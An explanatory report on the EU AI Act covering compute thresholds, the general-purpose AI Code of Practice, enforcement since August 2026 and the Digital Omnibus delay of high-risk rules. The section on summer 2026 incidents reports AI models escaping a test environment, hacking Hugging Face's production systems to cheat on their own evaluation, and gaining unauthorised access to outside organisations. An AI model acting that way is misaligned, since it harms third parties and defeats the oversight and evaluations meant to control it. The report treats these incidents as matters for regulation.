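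C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the line. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. The count also includes later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

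A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is the threshold's main appeal. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and change the threshold without a new law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the European rule covers considerably more models.

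### The four legal duties

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure, since a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

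The article is short and, like the high-risk articles, gives little detail on how to do any of this. Here, though, the Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap until harmonised standards exist. A developer may follow the code or show that it complies by other adequate means. Nearly a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society helped draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under independent chairs who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the date set in the Act and about three weeks before the duties applied.

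The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

A Californian company that plans to train a model above the threshold and sell it in Europe starts by writing a safety and security framework, which describes how it will judge risks and what it will do about them. The framework must define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one that the company's models have not reached. A tier might begin where a model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.

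The company must then assess four risks whatever it thinks of them:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must assess any it finds.

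To assess each risk, the company models how the harm could happen, runs evaluations and estimates the likelihood and severity. Evaluators must make a real effort to bring out the model's full capabilities, for example by giving it the tools an attacker would have. A model may pass a hacking test only when it has a code editor. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. Companies could end up using the second exception routinely, because few organisations can test frontier models in all four areas. A company that uses it must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

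The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. By release, it must give the AI Office a model report with its evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so this is not a licence. The company also defines its own risk tiers, and a developer with lenient tiers will find its models acceptable more often. As a check, the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

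The Act's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" becomes a set of deadlines for the first report. A company has two days if its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### What changed between the drafts

Before the final Code, the drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The most disputed change was to the list of risks.

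| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | Mandatory only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
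| Automated AI research | Listed | A capability to consider when assessing other risks | A capability to consider when assessing other risks |

Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March 2025 that the third draft reinterpreted the law by making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The final text partly addressed their complaint. Developers must consider these risks, but each decides whether they are systemic for its own model.

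A decent argument for the narrower list is that systemic risks are supposed to be specific to the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate against women as easily as a new one. On this view, discrimination belongs with the high-risk rules, which regulate hiring and credit scoring directly. The argument looks weaker now than it did in July 2025, because the Omnibus has since postponed those rules to December 2027.

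Two other changes reduced what outsiders learn. The March draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks, but the final text only lists non-retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture. It also requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full documents go to the AI Office, so journalists, academics and companies that build on the models depend on what the office or the developers choose to disclose.

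### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 names. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies whose interests had nearly led to the duties being dropped two years earlier. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

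Meta was the most prominent company that refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI in Europe, for example if they exposed trade secrets or delayed approvals. Weeks earlier, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both called the Code unworkable, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

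Google's change of position suggests that signing the Code was less burdensome than staying out. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must explain to the AI Office its own way of meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had voluntary safety frameworks built on capability tiers, and the Code resembles those frameworks, so much of the work was not new to them. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the Code improved safety, but it is also hard to argue that the Code was a heavy burden on the firms with the strongest models.

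### Powers since 2 August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that began on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

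The AI Office first asks the developer for information. If the answers don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. If it then has a serious concern, it can require safeguards or, as a last resort, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 7% ceiling given in some press reports applies to banned practices.

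Developers have a transitional period, until 2 August 2027, to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules, but they get no extra time for newer models.

The Commission also opened channels for reporting problems. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report the developer. A European software firm may notice errors in its supplier's documentation long before a regulator does, but it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

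Staffing is the obvious weakness. The unit that exercises these powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to read long technical reports from companies with far more staff and computing power, and may have to repeat some of the tests. For outside help, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and since June 2026 a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has been able to alert it to systemic risks. But the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and cannot replace permanent evaluators.

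### The incidents of summer 2026 and the first enforcement steps

The powers came at a difficult time. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

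These cases count against the argument France, Germany and Italy made in 2023 that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. OpenAI's models were being used only in a test, so there was no "application" to regulate, but they still harmed another company.

The Hugging Face hack also tested incident reporting. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, Gao reports. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the post or if Parliament was not told about it.

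On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models were asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright. A Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, instead says that all of the roughly 30 companies were asked about safety. Euractiv's account fits better with that of Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55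 duties.

If a company ignores such a request, the Commission has to send another request before it can fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv.

The Commission's language became sharper in September. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. On 16 September Commission President von der Leyen, whose simplification programme had produced the Omnibus, called for "pacing" frontier models, in the words of the Euronews headline *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).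 In October Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

By then the AI Office was looking at OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

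These are sensible questions, and without the Act the EU would have had no specific right to demand the answers from two American companies. But the enforcement steps made public by early December 2026 were all requests for information, and the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules. EU investigations usually move slowly, so four months is early for a fine. Frontier AI moves fast enough, however, that a company could release a stronger model while the AI Office was still studying its answers about the last one.

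### Models still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened in July at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law reaches models that escape from a test environment. The difficulty is in the definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, lays out the steps:

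1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
2. A provider is someone who places a model on the market under its own name.
3. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU.

A company may therefore have none of these duties for a model it uses only in its own laboratory, however dangerous the model is. The drafters had in mind a finished product that a company tests and then sells. Frontier developers now run strong models internally for months and sometimes withhold one from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

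Virkkunen disagrees and told Reuters that the law covers the whole life of a model. There is some support for this in the recitals, under which developers are expected to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. That would make little sense if the law did not apply before release. A company that eventually sells the model also has to report on its testing.

Each side is probably right about different cases. The AI Office has good grounds to ask how a developer contained a model during tests if that model is on sale in Europe or later goes on sale there. The case for jurisdiction over a model that is never released is much weaker. Sol was OpenAI's flagship, so the exemption may protect OpenAI less than it would protect a company whose purely experimental model had escaped. Requests for information are a cautious first step, because the AI Office can ask a developer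 with models already on the market about its security practices without first establishing jurisdiction over unreleased ones. A fine for the breakout itself would force a decision on that jurisdiction, quite possibly in court.

The Omnibus did not close the gap. Parliament and the Council adopted its final text on 29 June 2026, just before the incidents made the problem obvious. Some American states have gone a little further. Huxiu notes that Illinois's new law covers development as well as deployment, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

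### Why these duties kept their dates

A cynical explanation is that these rules survived because they mostly burden foreign developers, while the high-risk duties fall largely on European firms. Virkkunen said that the most capable models come from the United States and China.

National interest influenced which companies the EU's rules covered. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy fought binding rules when they thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have to follow them, then settled for a threshold above the models those companies had at the time.

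This explanation fits the events of 2025 and 2026 less well. The Decoder reported that Mistral was among the more than 45 companies that asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 and criticised the rules for powerful models. At least one European developer, then, still thought those rules mattered to it. Foreign companies can also apply pressure. Meta and Alphabet both attacked the Code, and American politicians had been complaining about European technology rules since early 2025. Rules that fall mainly on American companies are an easy target in a trade dispute, which might have made them harder to keep.

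The readiness of compliance tools explains the different treatment more directly. The law firm Cooley says the Annex III duties were postponed primarily because harmonised standards were missing. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code by July 2025, and most of the large developers had signed it. They also dealt with a single regulator, while the high-risk rules relied on authorities in 27 countries. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites.

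Even so, readiness was partly a political choice. The Commission could have cited the Code's missed deadline as a reason for delay, as it later did with the missing standards. Instead, it kept the date and relied on the year without enforcement to give companies time to adjust. This may have been easier because it involved a few dozen developers rather than thousands of vendors.

Timing also helped keep the duties for general-purpose models from being postponed. They had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and suspending a law that companies are already following is harder to defend than moving a future deadline. The breakouts of 2026 cannot have influenced the Omnibus, because its text was final before they became public, but they probably explain some of the Commission's firmness since August.

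Most of the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, while the high-risk duties were postponed. By then, more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The only general postponement of the transparency duties gave providers four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. These duties bind European companies as well as foreign ones, so this is partial evidence against the view that rules avoided postponement because they targeted foreign companies.

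## How the Commission moved from refusing a pause to proposing one, July to November 2025

On 4 July 2025 the European Commission ruled out a pause in the AI Act. On 19 November it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had been talking about a possible delay since early June, so the Commission's position changed less than it appears from these two dates.

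National ministers had just discussed a delay. The Czech Republic proposed two years, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned that simplification must not lead to deregulation (Luca Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect, and that she did not rule out postponing parts of the law. She then promised a decision by late August (Isabelle Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, wanted the law's implementation suspended until the standards were available (Stieffatre, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*).

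### The July letter and the Commission's answer

In a letter on 3 July, a group of company heads asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. It had 46 signatories at publication, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), and the list on the initiative's website later grew to 58. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. Many of the companies mainly use AI or build products on it, and some, such as the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker, are far from the technology industry. Personio, which sells software to personnel departments, had a more direct interest in the rules on hiring tools.

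The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and cited Draghi on Europe's competitiveness. They wanted the delay to give companies reasonable time to implement the rules and the EU time to simplify them further. If companies only need time to apply the standards, the delay can end some months after the standards appear. But if the aim is to simplify the rules, it lasts until legislators agree on lighter ones, and the duties that eventually apply may be weaker than the ones they first passed.

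They also wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start in August. One reason they gave was that the Code of Practice had not come out yet. The Commission published it a week later, which greatly weakened that argument.

The Commission rejected a pause on 4 July. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law, that the Commission had to enforce them, and that there was "very little we can do about it". This was a fair description of the Commission's role as an enforcer, but the Commission could also propose new dates to Parliament and the Council.

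The answer produced headlines such as Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). But Regnier also said the Commission took the concerns of industry and member states seriously, and he mentioned the simplification omnibus planned for later in the year. Another spokesperson said all options for the omnibus remained open, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

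A reporter at the briefing also pointed out a problem with the existing date. Virkkunen had told Politico that companies should have a year to comply after the standards were final. She expected the standards in August, but the reporter understood that they would not be final until the summer of 2026. If the reporter was right, giving companies a year would mean starting the high-risk duties no earlier than the summer of 2027. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

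Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, opposed a delay and said that the Commission's "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation" endangered fundamental rights. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable but that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needed to work.

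No decision came in August. Early that month, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that one was now expected in September at the earliest. He described companies as in limbo and said that the uncertainty gave opponents of the rules an opening to lobby for changes. The uncertainty also created a risk for firms that supported the law, since a vendor that spent money to meet the August 2026 deadline might find that its competitors had been right to wait.

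### Late standards and late authorities

The practical case for delay depended mainly on the harmonised standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and updated the request in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the November proposal, the new deadline was 31 August 2025, and the standards bodies missed it. Slides in the Council of the European Union's files give the new deadline as August 2026, with project delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Standards finished on 31 August 2025 would have left vendors eleven months to apply them. On the schedule in the slides, vendors would have had to comply before some of the standards were finished.

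Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, wrote for the AI Standards Hub that the delay surprised few of the people involved. He described a very large project in which hundreds of experts had argued over working methods, participation and governance. The experts had to reach broad agreement on technically sound standards and finish in time for August 2026, but these aims conflicted.

In mid-October the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up drafting. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even so, the bodies aimed to have the standards available only in the fourth quarter of 2026, at least two months after the Annex III duties were due to start. A smaller group can write faster, but fewer people have a say in questions such as how much bias testing is enough.

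Commission staff wrote that "many" member states had also missed a deadline, without giving a number. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which national authorities would supervise the Act and what penalties would apply. The delay was most serious for products that need an outside assessment, because a national authority has to approve the assessors first. A maker of biometric systems might have to hire an assessor in another country or wait to sell its product.

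According to its explanatory memorandum, the Commission itself was still preparing a dozen sets of guidelines in November, including those on which systems count as high-risk. A small company that didn't know whether the high-risk duties applied to it could hardly budget for them.

These delays were a strong reason to move the date, but they did not settle how long the postponement should be or what to do if the standards were late again. The Commission could also have written common specifications instead of waiting for the standards, though that would have taken time too.

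### Draghi asks for a pause

On 16 September von der Leyen and Draghi opened a conference the Commission held in Brussels to review its progress on Draghi's 2024 report. The European Commission's *The Draghi report* (2025), which records the event, describes 90% of the flagship initiatives in the Competitiveness Compass as directly inspired by Draghi's most pressing recommendations, so his opinion on the AI Act was likely to carry unusual weight.

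In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) wanted the EU to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". He had no complaint about the parts already in force. He said the bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes and guidelines had clarified responsibilities.

This request was more open-ended than a delay until the standards are ready. Draghi did not say what evidence would be enough or who would collect it. A pause also makes some of that evidence harder to get, because a rule's real cost and any benefit appear only when companies comply with it. Researchers can learn something from forecasts, regulatory sandboxes and firms that comply early, but an estimate made before a law applies may reflect uncertainty as much as the law's effects.

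Draghi also wanted regulators to enforce the rules through "ex post assessment", which means judging a model by what it can do in practice and the dangers it has already shown. This would substantively change the rules for high-risk systems, which are meant to find problems before sale. A regulator who waits for demonstrated harm from a CV-screening tool will usually act after applicants have been rejected, many without ever learning why.

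The figures in his speech did not concern the high-risk rules. He said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. The Act regulates developers of such models mainly through separate rules for general-purpose models, which he did not ask to pause. His figure for the cost of regulation came from research on the GDPR, which he said had made data about 20% more expensive for EU firms than for American ones. He spent most of the speech on other problems, including energy prices, investment, defence and public procurement.

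Euronews noted that businesses had been asking for the same thing for some time. Six days later Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that neither an "overall moratorium" nor a complete overhaul of the Act was on the table. Because he ruled out only an "overall" moratorium, his statement was compatible with delaying the high-risk rules alone, though Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) presented it as another refusal.

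### Whom the Commission consulted

The Commission opened its call for evidence on the omnibus on the day of Draghi's speech. In its announcement, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), it asked for research and best practices on "how to simplify its legislation" and linked the exercise to the targets of 25% and 35% for cutting administrative burdens. By asking how to simplify the laws, the Commission took for granted that they needed simplifying, though some respondents disagreed. Virkkunen said she wanted to make it easier to do business "without compromising our high standards of online fairness and safety".

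The call was one of several consultations that fed into the AI proposal.

| Consultation | Dates in 2025 | Responses or participants |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to increase the use of AI | 9 April to 4 June | 230 questionnaires, plus 287 responses to a related call for evidence |
| Panel of small and medium-sized firms | 4 September to 16 October | 106 |
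| "Reality check" on the AI Act, an online discussion | 16 September | About a dozen, two of them civil society organisations |
| Survey of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to apply parts of the Act early | 16 to 30 September | 44 |
| Call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus | 16 September to 14 October | 512 |

The staff document breaks down the 512 responses by type of respondent. (The explanatory memorandum counts 513.)

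| Respondent | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 35.9% | 184 |
| Companies | 27.2% | 139 |
| Citizens | 9.8% | 50 |
| NGOs | 9.4% | 48 |
| Academic and research institutions | 3.9% | 20 |
| Public authorities | 3.5% | 18 |
| Trade unions | 2.2% | 11 |
| Consumer organisations | 1.6% | 8 |
| Others | 6.6% | 34 |

Business associations and companies sent 63% of the responses. Two-thirds of the companies were small or medium-sized. About a quarter of all responses came from Belgium, more than from any other country, presumably because so many associations have their offices in Brussels.

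These shares do not measure public opinion, because anyone could respond and the organisations with the most at stake and the most staff were the most likely to. Businesses were the best source on some questions, such as which documents they lacked, but a poor source on how a delay would affect other people. Someone whom a biased hiring tool will reject in 2027 does not know it yet and has no reason to answer a consultation about digital simplification. Trade unions and consumer organisations could speak for such people, but together they sent only about 19 responses.

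The call also covered cookies, data sharing, cybersecurity and digital identity. The staff document does not report how many of the 512 responses discussed the AI Act, so the percentages, which cover the whole consultation, do not measure opinion on the high-risk timetable.

### What each group asked for

The high-risk rules were the most debated AI topic in the call for evidence. A broad majority of the businesses, especially the large ones, wanted to change the timetable but disagreed about how. Some wanted a grace period, usually of one year, in which the rules would apply without penalties. Others wanted to postpone the rules until the standards were published, with suggested delays of 6 to 24 months. A third group preferred separate timetables or rules for different industries, an idea popular with makers of medical devices, machinery, trains and cars.

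Almost all the NGOs, along with some citizens and standardisation bodies, opposed slowing down the work. They argued that a delay would send a bad signal to companies about to invest in compliance, which is partly an economic argument about the cost to firms that prepare early. NGOs, citizens and trade unions also warned against lowering the Act's level of protection.

Many small firms asked mainly for support tools, guidance, simpler procedures and subsidised conformity assessments, and did not necessarily want the law to change. Many associations of small firms said that simplification should leave alone the essential rules that had created a level playing field for them. On this point the associations were closer to the NGOs than to the large companies, although the July letter had presented its request as a benefit to companies of every size.

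The separate panel of small firms gave similar answers. Asked about their difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools, and 13% named uncertainty about which authority was responsible. Asked what would help most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% a contact point for free advice, and 23% staff training. Delay was not among the reported answers, possibly because the question was about kinds of support. The panel was small, with about a third of the firms based in Greece and none reported from Germany.

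The participants in the reality check, most of them from companies, asked for clearer standards, more assessment bodies and guidance on the duty to train staff in AI. A business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 for every high-risk project, and one company said it had ten people working on compliance and coordination. Nobody had checked these figures, and the participants had volunteered for a meeting meant to find problems. The figures are useful as examples of what firms expected to spend but are weak evidence of the average.

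In the survey of AI Pact companies, 75% of respondents complained of ambiguous requirements and missing guidance, and 52.5% of delays in standardisation. The second figure fits 21 companies out of 40, so the decimal point suggests more precision than the survey had. The companies also chose which sections to answer, but they had the advantage of having already tried to comply. When asked about remedies, 72% called a single website for all guidance and tools the most helpful measure, and the Commission had recently launched one.

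Commission staff slightly changed the meaning of some of these answers when they used them to support a delay. In the Apply AI consultation, the obstacle AI developers cited most often, in 62 replies, was a lack of standards, guidance or other tools. Later in the document, the staff write that 77.5% of companies developing AI said their main challenge was meeting the high-risk timetable. This appears to be the same answer, since 62 out of 80 is 77.5%. The two complaints are related, but a firm that cannot meet the deadline needs a later one, while a firm that lacks guidance may be satisfied if the guidance arrives on time.

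The staff also recorded that stakeholders "across all groups" wanted a targeted approach and no significant overhaul of the Act. Businesses and NGOs both wanted to keep the framework, but businesses wanted to remove particular burdens, while NGOs were wary of any amendment. They could therefore agree in rejecting an overhaul and still disagree about almost every change the Commission was considering.

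### How the proposal compared with the requests

On 23 October the European Council asked for further ambitious simplification packages, including on digital rules. The Commission presented its proposal four weeks later.

| Request | Main supporters | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk duties | July letter | Delay of up to 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products |
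| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | July letter | No |
| Changing the threshold for systemic risk | Several large businesses, especially from outside Europe | No |
| No delay | Almost all NGOs, some citizens and standardisation bodies | No |
| More time to mark the output of AI systems already on sale | Many respondents, especially businesses | Six months, until 2 February 2027 |
| More freedom in monitoring high-risk systems after sale | Several businesses | Yes |
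| No registration of systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk class | Respondents to the call for evidence | Yes |
| More supervision by the AI Office | Businesses and many member states | Yes, for certain systems built on general-purpose models or used in very large online platforms |
| Guidance and support tools | Small firms, and many respondents in every group | Mostly through separate guidelines and services |

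Large businesses got much of what they wanted on the high-risk rules, but a shorter delay than the July letter had requested. They did not get the pause for general-purpose models or a new threshold. The Commission tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, and set final dates in case these never came. This was close to what SMEunited, the association of small businesses, had requested. Small firms also got simplified quality management, which the original Act had reserved for the smallest companies, but the proposal contained no subsidies for their assessments. The NGOs lost on the question they cared about most, although the proposal left the requirements for high-risk systems, such as testing and human oversight, largely unchanged.

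Two days later the Commission presented the package to national officials. The introduction to its slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), describes simplification as a "support tool to EU competitiveness", but the slide on the high-risk timetable names only late standards and late national authorities. The Commission thus justified the delay on practical grounds, while competitiveness explained why the delay came in a larger package that would also remove duties. For example, vendors would no longer have to register tools they had judged exempt. Late standards do not explain that change, which the Commission justified separately as a cut in unnecessary administrative work.

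### Why there was no impact assessment

The Commission normally studies the options, costs and benefits of an important bill before proposing it. It did not do so for these amendments. Its stated reasons, in the explanatory memorandum, were that the amendments were "technical in nature", that they would help to implement rules legislators had already agreed, and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

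The claim about options is hard to accept. Respondents to the Commission's own consultation had proposed a grace period without penalties, a postponement linked to standards, and different dates for different industries. The Commission could have compared these with a fixed new date, with common specifications written in place of the late standards, or with keeping the original date and giving small firms more help. The effects would have differed. Under a grace period without penalties, for example, the vendor of a CV tool would still have had a legal duty to test it from August 2026, and a company considering the tool could have asked for the results. A postponement removes that duty while it lasts.

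The word "technical" fits some of the changes well, such as common codes for classifying assessment bodies and a single application for bodies that need approval under two laws, which few people outside the field would need to debate. It fits the delay less well because, although the wording of the high-risk requirements hardly changes, people who apply for jobs or loans between August 2026 and December 2027 lose protections they would otherwise have had. Other measures were choices about who should have power or responsibility. The Commission wanted to move supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to its own AI Office, which it estimated would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. It also wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Finally, the proposal would let developers of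 all AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which the original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do. That might well reduce discrimination, but it also raises a significant privacy question.

The Commission argued that the amendments would not affect fundamental rights because they changed neither which systems the Act covers nor the substantive requirements for those systems. But if the requirements protect people, applying them 16 months later protects fewer people. The loss might be small if vendors could not have complied properly without standards anyway, which an impact assessment could have examined.

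The staff document does contain some analysis. It discusses each measure and its likely effects, has a section on preserving the Act's objectives, draws on the impact assessment for the original bill, and estimates the savings for businesses and public authorities. Its annexes include a "competitiveness check" and a check of the effects on small firms, but no matching annex on fundamental rights. The staff admitted that no reliable calculation of the Act's compliance costs existed. This limits what any assessment could have measured, but also weakens the case for treating the costs as already known.

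Lack of time was a better excuse for skipping the assessment. Parliament and the Council had to agree on the new dates before 2 August 2026, and a full assessment would have taken months. The Commission could have made this argument openly, but it would then have had to explain why it did not start the assessment in June, when Virkkunen first raised the possibility of a delay. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, suggested that members of Parliament could still ask for an assessment of the data and privacy proposals, but said it was too late for the AI bill, which was in the final stage of negotiations.

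### The Ombudsman's finding on other fast-tracked laws

On 25 November 2025, six days after the AI proposal, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other laws without impact assessments. The Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concerned three earlier files: the first omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties; bills against migrant smuggling; and changes to farm policy.

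In all three cases the Commission had skipped the usual steps because it considered the matter urgent. Its rules allow this but do not define urgency, and it had relied on grounds as different as its leadership's priorities, geopolitical shifts and public protests. Anjinho also criticised poor records of who had approved the exceptions, late publication of the supporting analysis, and consultations that were too narrow in the sustainability and farm cases. For the sustainability omnibus, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft. Anjinho found that these failings together amounted to maladministration, and recommended a definition of urgency and a procedure to keep fast-tracked lawmaking open and based on evidence.

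The AI proposal avoided some of these faults. The Commission ran a four-week public call for evidence, consulted small firms separately and dated its supporting analysis the same day as the bill. It also gave a different reason for not doing an impact assessment, citing the technical nature of the changes rather than urgency. The decision therefore does not show that the Commission broke its rules in the AI case.

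One of Anjinho's later criticisms does apply to how the Commission consulted on the AI bill. In April 2026 the Commission announced that calls for evidence would be the main way to involve the public in urgent legislation. Anjinho was not convinced that this was enough, because such calls come early, when the public knows little about the options. Anjinho said people should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred options once they are ready. The call on the Digital Omnibus closed five weeks before the Commission published its text, so respondents could say whether they wanted a delay but could not comment on the dates or conditions the Commission proposed.

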